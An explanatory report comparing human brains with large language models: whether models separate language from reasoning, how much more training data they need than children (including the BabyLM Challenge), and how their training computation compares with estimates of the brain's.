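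They did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters each. Five tasks were formal, such as making verbs agree with their subjects or forming the plural of an invented word. Five were functional, such as remembering which object is in which box or choosing a year later than 1842 for the end of a war. They then compared the circuits in two ways.

One measure was overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. If models had a single language network like the brain's, the formal tasks would overlap far more. Some of the overlap came from connections that all the circuits shared, mostly between the layers' feed-forward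 blocks, which process each token separately. Removing them lowered the overall median only from 0.11 to 0.10.

The other measure was cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit for one task can do another. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between formal and functional tasks, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. All of these are low, since a circuit that could fully do another task would score about 1, but the pattern fits the brain better. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could do them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster, and the separation was clearer for individual neurons than for connections.

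The two measures can disagree because two circuits might share only a few connections, but those few might account for most of the circuits' performance. Hanna and colleagues prefer cross-task faithfulness for this reason, and their result is best read as weak evidence for a division. They also added two tasks that involve no real language, simple sums in symbols and repeating a random token. The circuits for these overlapped with the formal-task circuits about as little as the other functional circuits did. This partly answers van Dijk and colleagues, since the division doesn't seem to come just from how the questions were worded.

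Models process linguistic form in a less unified way than people do. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for the units in seven models that responded most to each of 67 points of English grammar. Different kinds of agreement, such as those in "this man" and "the dog barks", shared many units. Other kinds of rule shared few, and no unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67. Removing the units for a given rule lowered accuracy on that rule by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units, but the averages for individual models ranged from 0.8% to 20.9%. In contrast, all parts of the human language network respond to both grammar and word meaning.

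### A clearer division in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that models divide up their work as the brain does. The MIT group, which included Evelina Fedorenko, studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, much larger than those in the earlier circuit studies. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each of which corresponds to a network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world and social reasoning.

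For each task, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the right answer and kept the top 0.1%. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. Then they disabled one task's neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. They avoided the problem with zeros by giving each neuron the value it would have had for an altered version of the question, and got similar results with other methods.

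| Domain whose neurons they disabled | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The row for language describes the closest parallel in a model to patients with aphasia. Models that lost neurons for a language task made grammatical mistakes but mostly kept their ability to reason. Those that lost neurons for physical reasoning wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

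Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This makes it less likely that the finer divisions come only from vocabulary, because GPT-2 also represents the difference between words about feelings and words about objects. The result also suggests that separating language from the rest is not enough to make a model reason.

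This organisation may be less brain-like than it appears. Five of the eight language tasks test some kind of agreement, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues had already found to share units, so the language domain may look more unified than it would with a wider choice of grammar. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains using what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks. The division is also far from complete, since the 3.0% overlap between domains is dozens of times what two random sets of 0.1% of neurons would share.

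A smaller study from October 2026, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, isolates the effect of the question's format. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) gave five models the same sums in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"), and the circuits for the two versions were similar. When the task was to write the same sum out in words without solving it, the models used a different circuit. The task therefore affected the circuit more than the input format did.

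They also compared two tasks that look alike to a linguist because both depend on how smaller parts nest inside larger ones. One was finding which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other was finding the central word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. The circuit the models used for one task could not do the other. Some experiments on people have found that the structure of a sum can influence how they process a sentence, so the models may keep arithmetic and grammar further apart than people do. Kisako and colleagues caution that low overlap doesn't prove independence, because a few shared connections can account for much of what a circuit does.

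The findings of Hanna and colleagues and Han and colleagues contradict each other less than they seem to. Hanna and colleagues put remembering the contents of boxes, comparing years and recalling capital cities into one functional group, although the brain may not treat these as one kind of task. Han and colleagues split reasoning into domains and used larger models that were better at reasoning. Both groups found that the parts of a model that handle grammar contribute little to reasoning. The evidence that models have a single language area is much weaker.

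### How far the gap has closed

The models that Mahowald and colleagues criticised had learned mostly by predicting text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks to a model straight after pre-training, with no worked solutions by people. The model's score on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning and recheck its steps because this led to correct answers more often.

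By 2026 models had gone well beyond school competitions, with an OpenAI model disproving Erdős's conjecture on unit distances. The best models have closed the gap in formal reasoning that Mahowald and colleagues described, and models have solved some problems that every mathematician who tried them had failed to solve, so it is no longer accurate to describe AI as good at language but bad at thought.

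The gap has also narrowed in ordinary open models. In tests by Han and colleagues, average accuracy ranged from 81% in physical reasoning to 85% in language, so the models were about as good at thinking tasks as at grammar. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' ability, because the tasks were simple and the researchers kept only those that the models could mostly do.

Other parts of functional competence are harder to judge. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, based on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous and colleagues wrote that reasoning models were still fragile and that minor changes to a task could make them fail where people would cope. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) gives an example, using puzzles about how different languages build their number words. The French for 97, for instance, is "quatre-vingt-dix-sept", or 4 ×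 20 + 10 + 7. Models did worse on such puzzles when the plus and times signs were missing or unfamiliar, while many people can work out the system without them. Both findings concern models from 2025 or earlier and may not apply to the best current models, which have improved since. The evidence for a weakness in memory is stronger. Using language in the world includes keeping track of a situation over weeks, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

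### Whether models needed a separate system for thought

This history can be read as showing that Mahowald and colleagues were right about the design. On this reading, models learned language through prediction, and developers then added what was missing, using reinforcement learning and tools such as a code interpreter or a proof checker to play the role of the brain's multiple demand network. Mahowald and colleagues' narrower claim, that word prediction alone may not lead to mastery of functional competence, has held up fairly well, since the models that do original mathematics had a great deal of training beyond word prediction.

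The other reading is that one network learned to do both, so the brain's division is not required. DeepSeek's experiment supports this reading. The company changed the weights of a network that had already learned to predict text, without adding a separate reasoning module or giving the model tools during the test. Hanna and colleagues also cite evidence that further training mostly strengthens circuits a model already has, although that evidence came from simpler kinds of training than the long reinforcement learning behind recent models.

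Tools are a better candidate for a separate system. When a model writes a program to search a million cases, part of the reasoning happens in the program, which is clearly not a language network. But the model still has to choose what to search for and interpret the result, so tools can account for only part of the improvement.

Han and colleagues' findings support a position between the two readings. The models they studied were not designed with separate modules, but training produced partly separate sets of neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning. They take this as a sign that specialisation may be a general property of intelligent systems, much as biologists take the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats as a sign that wings are useful. They note that saving energy, one proposed reason for the brain's division, can't explain the division in models, because training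 doesn't penalise using more neurons. They propose instead that specialisation reduces interference between computations. To predict the last page of a detective novel, a model may need to reason about motives, physical clues and logic at once. Using separate neurons for each stops these computations from disrupting each other and lets the model learn about one without overwriting another.

The comparison with wings is imperfect because birds and bats evolved wings separately, whereas LLMs learn from text that human brains produced. Some of the division between language and thought in LLMs could therefore come from the way people write. If the division does appear by itself, engineers didn't need neuroscience to get it, and the brain would not have been much use as a guide even though it has the right design.

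Two experiments would help to separate the readings. In the simpler one, researchers would take a model straight after pre-training, train a copy with reinforcement learning and no tools, and find the neurons on which the copy's new skill depends. If the training had built a separate system for thought, disabling those neurons would return the copy's reasoning to its old level and leave its grammar intact. If one network handled both language and thought, the gains would lie largely in parts that language also uses, so disabling them would damage grammar too. Testing the same models with tools would then show how much of the remaining gain comes from outside the network.

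That experiment would show whether models have a separate system, but not whether they need one. To test the need, researchers would have to train matched models on the same data with the same amount of computation, penalising some for sharing neurons between language and reasoning and others for keeping them apart. If the models with shared neurons solved unfamiliar problems just as well, models would not need the brain's division. If they did worse at every model size, engineers would have a reason to build the division in. Some models should also get an equally strong penalty based on an arbitrary grouping of tasks, because any extra constraint can make a model worse. Badr AlKhamissi and others have tried part of this by training a model whose specialised sub-networks follow the brain's divisions. According to Han and colleagues, the model kept its reasoning performance and became easier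 to interpret and steer. This is evidence that the division does no harm, but showing that models need it would require evidence that they do worse without it.

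## How much data people and models need

Language models learn from far more text than any person ever encounters. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to estimates in Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. That is 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12, long after they have mastered their native language. The data gap is the difference between how much experience a person and a model need to reach a given skill. If a brain can learn a language from so little, it seems to have something engineers should copy, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what the comparison includes.

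### Working out the ratio

The developers of the strongest closed models don't publish the size of their training sets. DeepSeek, which does, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. An English token is about three quarters of a word, so this is roughly 11 trillion words. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need about 250,000 years to read them all.

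| Person | Words heard | DeepSeek-V3's words, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler starting to speak in sentences (low estimate) | 10 million | 1,100,000 |
| Child of 12 who hears little speech | 24 million | 460,000 |
| Child of 12 who hears a lot | 84 million | 130,000 |
| Round upper limit for childhood | 100 million | 110,000 |

The toddler's figure of 10 to 30 million words comes from the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, whom Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. The size of the gap depends as much on the model chosen as on the child, so published estimates range from three to six orders of magnitude. Meta trained Llama 2, from 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, which is only about 15,000 times the upper limit for childhood.

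The model and the child in this ratio also learned different things. DeepSeek-V3's text included many languages, a lot of computer code and more facts than anyone could remember, none of which a 12-year-old has learned by listening to English at home. To measure the data gap for language alone, researchers have to train models on only as many words as a child encounters and test what they learn.

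### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, teams in an annual contest called the BabyLM Challenge have trained models from scratch on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller category. Ten million words is about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers supply transcribed conversations, children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles.

The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "The boys hurt themselves" and "The boys hurt himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the expected answer about 89% of the time, and the majority vote of 20 people matches it 96% of the time. Other tests cover skills such as judging whether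 one sentence follows from another, and teams may give their models extra training for these.

| Model | BLiMP after 10 million words | BLiMP after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best standard model, 2023 | 63% | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 81% | 86% |

The winners slightly outperformed Llama 2, which scored 84% on the same test after training on about 15,000 times as much text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-BERT came within 2.5 percentage points of an individual person.

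Both winners learned mainly by gap-filling, which means predicting hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Most LLMs instead predict each word only from the words before it. ELC-BERT also let each layer use a weighted mix of all the earlier layers' outputs. GPT-BERT combined gap-filling with next-word prediction in one network, and it performed well when about seven eighths of its training was gap-filling. None of these methods came from studying children, who hear the words of a sentence in order.

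Ideas drawn from children or linguistics fared worse. The most popular was curriculum learning, which usually means giving the model short or simple sentences first. In the 2024 results, entries that used it scored 3.6 points lower on average than comparable entries, a difference just short of statistical significance. Entries that built in assumptions about language scored 7.3 points lower. Entries with new training objectives, new architectures or custom collections of text scored 3.5 to 4.8 points higher. These are correlations across 64 models whose teams labeled their own methods, so they could partly reflect which teams were most experienced. But they fit Sutton's warning about building in human knowledge.

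The near-human scores need two qualifications. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a much larger language model. GPT-BERT therefore benefited indirectly from the trillions of words used to train that larger model, in addition to its own 100 million. The 2023 and 2024 contests also did not limit how many times a model could train on the same text, and entries that used more computation tended to score higher.

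Since 2025 the BabyLM rules have capped total exposure at ten times the size of the text. For example, reading a 1,000-word article ten times uses 10,000 words of the exposure limit but only 1,000 of the text limit (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). Progress slowed under the cap. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-BERT within the new limit as a baseline, and its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests. The winning 100-million-word entry, which was trained to restore text after words were progressively removed, scored 58.4. In the smaller category, the winner concentrated its training on the words that were hardest for it to predict and beat the baseline by one point.

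The 2026 BabyLM round added a category for English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on BLiMP was 80.75% as of 6 May. That was well below GPT-BERT's 2024 score, though it was an early snapshot of the leaderboard.

### What the small models have not learned

A child learns more than grammar from 100 million words. In 2024 the organisers added a test of basic world knowledge, which again asks models to choose the more sensible of two options. Most models scored close to the 50% that guessing would produce, and the best reached 58.4%.

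Even in grammar, some important failures don't show up in the average. A speaker of English turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who moved the first "is" to the front would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely hear such questions, yet they form them correctly. Noam Chomsky and many other linguists have concluded that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be.

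In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the contest and related research with such cases in mind. On a test of these cases, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and models barely beat chance on forming questions, whether they had read 10 or 50 million words. They conclude that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently matches people. They consider adults a fair standard because children's grammar is close to an adult's by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

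They also found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They infer that children and LLMs learn in different ways. That may be so, but BLiMP covers common grammar that appears in almost any English text, so it isn't a sensitive test of whether the kind of text matters.

Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that models can learn the nested structure of sentences even from realistic amounts of text, and that such experiments could help settle what children must be born with. The newer results on forming questions weaken the first claim for some structures but support the second. Bazin and colleagues conclude only that these models haven't shown that learners can do without an inborn grammar, not that one is necessary.

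### Memory and replay

Models are also much worse at grammar when the words are rare, whereas people cope with unfamiliar words fairly well. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested whether people do better because they can recall individual experiences. They drew on the theory that the hippocampus is a fast memory store, which also lay behind DeepMind's account of experience replay.

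They took a small GPT-2 model trained on 50 million words from the BabyLM collection and gave it a store of its own training text. For each position in the text, the store records the network's internal representation of the preceding words, together with the word that came next. When the model processes a new sentence, it finds the most similar stored contexts, usually 16 of them, and mixes what followed them with its own prediction:

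p(next word) = 0.25 × p(memory) + 0.75 × p(network)

Suppose a sentence begins "The okapis that the keeper feeds". The network gives "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" 0.24, because "okapis" is rare and "keeper" is singular. If "are" followed 12 of the 16 stored contexts and "is" followed the other four, and all 16 count equally, "are" rises to about 0.37 and "is" drops to about 0.29. The model now favors the correct verb without any change to its weights.

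| Type of grammar | Common words, before → after | Rare words, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between subject and verb | 91% → 90% | 60% → 76% |
| Questions with words like "who" and "what" | 92% → 88% | 61% → 70% |
| Relative clauses | 88% → 89% | 48% → 65% |

The memory therefore helped where the network was weakest, and a larger GPT-2 trained on web text showed the same pattern. But a gap of 14 to 24 points remained between common and rare words. Retrieving sentences with similar meanings helped little. The model benefited mostly from examples with the same grammatical structure, which suggests that a useful memory has to be organised around the right features.

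This modestly supports the idea of using the brain as a blueprint for AI. The hypothesis came from neuroscience, but the retrieval method was an engineering technique from 2020. The store also keeps an exact record of the training text, unlike the hippocampus.

A study from Uri Hasson's group at Princeton comes closer to a child's actual experience. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes recordings of 17 infants in 15 American homes, made for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. In November 2026 the Russian science site N + 1 covered an experiment in which the group used audio from eight of the children (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*).

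The group built a separate model for each child, and each model started with no knowledge of language. One part of the model cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict what came next. Each model heard its child's recordings in order, day by day, and replayed each day's recordings at the end of that day to imitate memory consolidation during sleep. After about a simulated year, the models could recognise the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words at almost the same pace as real children.

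Models given only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, as did models without the nightly replay. These results are the best evidence so far that a model can learn part of language from one child's input, but they concern only recognising words, which is much less than understanding them or using them in sentences. The replay also gave the models more practice on the same speech, so some of its benefit may have come from repetition rather than anything specific to sleep.

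### Children also see, touch and hear

Comparing only words leaves out most of what a child takes in. In 2024 Yann LeCun made this point with an estimate of how much information reaches a four-year-old through the eyes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, each carrying about 10 bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

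LeCun compared the child's visual input with an LLM's training data of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and concluded that the child had seen about 50 times more data. His multiplication is right, giving a ratio of 58, but his figure of 10 bytes per fibre per second is weak. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, a little over one byte per fibre, and LeCun used about one byte in later talks. At that rate the child has received about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, only four times as much as DeepSeek-V3's text at 2 bytes per token.

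Even the lower estimate makes it hard to argue that children learn from little data overall, but it does less to explain how they learn language. Blind children learn to speak largely without difficulty, as Mueller and colleagues note, although they still have touch, sound and other people to learn from. In the BabyLM contest, teams could also train on captioned pictures, but no such entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models. That may only show that small models are bad at combining pictures with text.

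Sight seems more useful for learning what words refer to than for learning grammar. In one experiment, a boy named Sam wore a head-mounted camera for 61 hours between the ages of six and 25 months, about 1% of his waking time. Researchers trained a simple network on the video frames and a transcript of about 250,000 words, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. The network learned to match words to images without any built-in knowledge of language. Children's sensory experience may therefore help explain why text-only BabyLM models do badly on word meaning and knowledge of the world, but it may explain less of the gap in grammar.

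### Evolution as pre-training

Another objection is that a newborn's brain already reflects hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so perhaps the fair comparison is between a child's learning and the short final stage of a model's training. Zador and colleagues made the related point in 2022 that animals are born with most of the skills they need or can learn them quickly.

In 2019, Anthony Zador described a limit on how much of the brain's wiring the genome can specify, which he called the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A complete wiring list would need about 36 bits per synapse to identify the receiving neuron among 86 billion. For 100 trillion synapses, that comes to 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even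 DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, take up almost 900 times as much space as the genome.

Evolution therefore cannot have passed on a trained network, only a compact set of rules. A short rule such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type" can set up millions of connections. The genome could also encode a good way of learning, which would matter more than any particular set of connections. The genome's limited capacity rules out the strong version of the objection, in which evolution supplied the equivalent of trillions of words, but evolution could still have made children much better learners.

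In 2024 Zador, Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi and Alexei Koulakov published an experiment based on this argument. They trained an ordinary network, then trained a far smaller one to reproduce its weights. The small network, which represents the genome, takes short labels for a sending unit and a receiving unit and outputs the strength of the connection between them. It can then generate a new large network that has not been trained on any data.

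Several standard networks still worked after being compressed by factors of hundreds or more, and some of the networks regenerated from the compressed versions performed almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. They also adapted better to new tasks on complex problems, but not on simple ones. The researchers think compression removes details that matter only for the original task.

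These networks were small and did not learn language, so the result is far from explaining how children learn it. The method also compresses a network that has already been trained, so the first generation saves no data, and later generations save no more than they would by copying the weights. The better adaptation to new tasks is therefore the more interesting finding for engineers.

### Learning from a few examples

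Trained LLMs can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games faster than the median person. One could argue that people should be compared with trained models, and that the data gap has closed.

That is a good argument about how quickly trained models learn, but it doesn't reduce the data needed to train them. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanism behind learning from a prompt appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, roughly 20 to 40 times a child's 100 million words. They had hoped to test BabyLM models with prompts but found that the models had been trained on too little text for prompting to work reliably.

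What a model learns from examples also depends on what it learned before. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models only on text that fitted the American school curriculum up to the age of about 11. The collection had 88 billion tokens, more than 800 times what a child of that age has heard. Examples in the prompt, larger models and reinforcement learning all improved performance on material within the curriculum, but none meaningfully improved performance on mathematics beyond it.

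By contrast, an 11-year-old can learn algebra from a textbook and a few months of lessons. Comparing this with a model learning from a prompt is a little unfair, because the lessons contain much more new material. Still, the comparison suggests that a prompt mainly brings out abilities a model already has, at least for models of up to 5 billion parameters. The largest models have far more abilities to bring out, which may be why they seem to learn so fast.

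### Choosing and interacting

Children also influence what they hear. They point at things, ask questions and get corrections, while a model in pre-training receives whatever text comes next. This difference could matter a great deal, since a learner should need fewer examples if it can ask about what it doesn't understand.

In 2025 the BabyLM organisers tested a simple form of interactive learning by letting a small model learn from a larger one. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story and a version of Llama scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54.4 on the language tests, slightly ahead of the organisers' own interactive model at 54.1 but behind a plain GPT-2 trained on text without interaction, at 55.4. Charpentier and colleagues accept that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pre-training. The small model's data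 allowance is also hard to interpret, because its teacher was trained on trillions of words.

Evidence from children is mixed too. Studies of English-speaking families suggest that speech addressed to the child helps and that overheard speech has limited value. But Bazin and colleagues note that Tsimane children in Bolivia learn their language despite hearing very little speech addressed to them. Hasson's models kept pace with children's vocabulary without having any conversations.

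Choosing what a model trains on looks more promising than having it learn through conversation. Orderings that researchers devised, such as easy sentences first, haven't reliably helped, but Bazin and colleagues report that training improves substantially when the order depends on how the model is doing. The 2025 winner that concentrated on hard-to-predict words applied the same principle. Engineers can discover this principle without studying children, though children's curiosity may work in a similar way.

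### What the gap implies for design

For ordinary grammar, the BabyLM results suggest that much of the gap between the data people and models need came from how engineers trained the models. With the same 100 million words, a different architecture and training objective raised the grammar score from 75% to 85%, matching a model trained on trillions of words. The winning models still learned by backpropagation, so they offer no evidence that matching people requires a more brain-like learning rule.

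Rare constructions are a better argument for built-in structure, because training the models on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help them with questions. The genomic bottleneck suggests that any such structure in children must be compact. It may be closer to a general preference for nested patterns than to a list of rules about English, since hand-built linguistic assumptions have also done poorly in BabyLM. Liu and Kim's memory is another kind of structure that helps, but much of the gap between models and people remains.

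Changing the data matters most for knowledge, because no learning rule can recover a fact that the text neither contains nor implies. Most of DeepSeek-V3's text taught it things that no child knows, so a large part of the 110,000-to-one ratio is weak evidence about the brain. Training on text that resembles a child's experience has brought little benefit by itself, but frequent repetition, pictures and examples chosen for the learner may each help with particular skills.

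The advantage of better design also seems to shrink as data grows. ELC-BERT scored 17 points higher than the standard model after training on 10 million words and 10 points higher after 100 million, though the gap narrowed partly because scores near the human level have less room to rise. A company with trillions of words of English therefore has little reason to copy how efficiently children learn grammar. People who build robots or work with languages that have few written records have much more reason to, because they can't easily collect more data.

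## How much computation and energy brains and models use

Companies with plenty of text still have to pay for the chips and electricity to process it, whereas a human brain runs on about 20 watts. For these companies, the compute gap (the difference in computation or energy use between a brain and a model) may therefore be a better reason to copy the brain than the data gap. Energy use is fairly easy to compare, but computation is harder because brains don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so researchers have to estimate how much arithmetic would do the same job.

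### Estimating the brain's computation

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do any mental task a person can. The report's main method multiplies three quantities.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
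| FLOP needed to model each arrival | 1 | 100 |
| **Total** | **10¹³ FLOP/s** | **10¹⁷ FLOP/s** |

None of the three is known precisely. Synapses decay soon after death and are visible only under an electron microscope, so estimates of their number vary about tenfold. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and some older estimates took that as the average, but electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and estimated the actual average in the cortex at 0.16.

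The number of FLOP needed per spike depends on how much synaptic detail matters. If a spike pushes the receiving cell towards or away from firing by a fixed amount, one addition is enough. In a real synapse the push builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and modelling this takes 40 FLOP by one published estimate. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves some room for processes the simple model omits.

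Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. These figures estimate what would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to see whether you have enough for a new one, which might need far fewer if it were better designed.

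Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at low precision, so one chip may already match a brain's arithmetic speed. But it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, and storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 1,250 chips.

### Neurons with branching dendrites

A neuron's dendrites can process incoming signals before they reach the cell body. Counting one operation per spike leaves out this processing and treats the neuron like an artificial unit.

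A single standard unit can't perform one well-known task: being active only when exactly one of its two inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1. To do this, it would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b to both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, would be positive too. The unit must also be inactive when both inputs are 0, so b can't be positive. But then w₁ + w₂ + b is positive, so the unit is wrongly active when both inputs are 1.

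In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from neurons in human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. Some dendrites produced pulses that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and smaller when the input was stronger. In a computer model of such a cell, this let one neuron respond to either of two inputs but not to both together.

In the same year, David Beniaguev and colleagues measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers of 128 channels each to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond. This is the source of the figure of five to eight layers per neuron. The network uses about 20 million FLOP to simulate each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If all of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons needed that much, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s,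 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was sufficient. The amount of computation needed to predict a system also doesn't show how much the system can compute. Predicting a hurricane's path may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't perform a supercomputer's calculations for us.

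Erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If it performed those 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, it could erase only three or four bits per operation, far fewer than ordinary digital arithmetic erases. Neurons are therefore very unlikely to do that much arithmetic the way a chip does, even if simulating them requires it.

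The branching shape of dendrites may also limit how much computation they add, an argument Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 FLOP and deciding whether to fire takes about 10, or about 1,010 in total. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each of which adds its own 100 inputs and applies its own rule, the branches take 10 × 110 = 1,100 FLOP and the cell body takes another 20, or about 1,120 in total. A tree can't have more such branches than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

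That limit holds if the model already recalculates every input at every moment. Carlsmith's formula counts FLOP only when a spike arrives, so having to recalculate the branches every millisecond could raise the total a hundredfold or more. There is good evidence that a biological neuron can do more than one artificial unit, but how much more is still uncertain.

### A lifetime of learning and a training run

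Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a 30-year-old's brain has therefore done the equivalent of

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

and the full range runs from 10²² to 10²⁶.

A model's computation is easier to work out if its developer publishes the details. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to run the network and four to work out how to adjust it. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

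| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

The figures for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Most developers of newer models have not published figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs of 2026 have probably passed 10²⁷ operations.

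These numbers cover only the final training run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that companies use many times as much on experiments and on models they never release. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop overall.

The gap between models and people is much smaller in computation than in data. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 100,000 times as many words as a child hears, but the training took only about three times as much computation as a brain does in 30 years. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain would have done 30 times as much as the model. So people may learn from so little text partly because their brains do far more computation for each word. This is hard to test because most of the brain's activity has nothing to do with words, but it fits the BabyLM results, where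 entries that used more computation on the same text tended to score higher.

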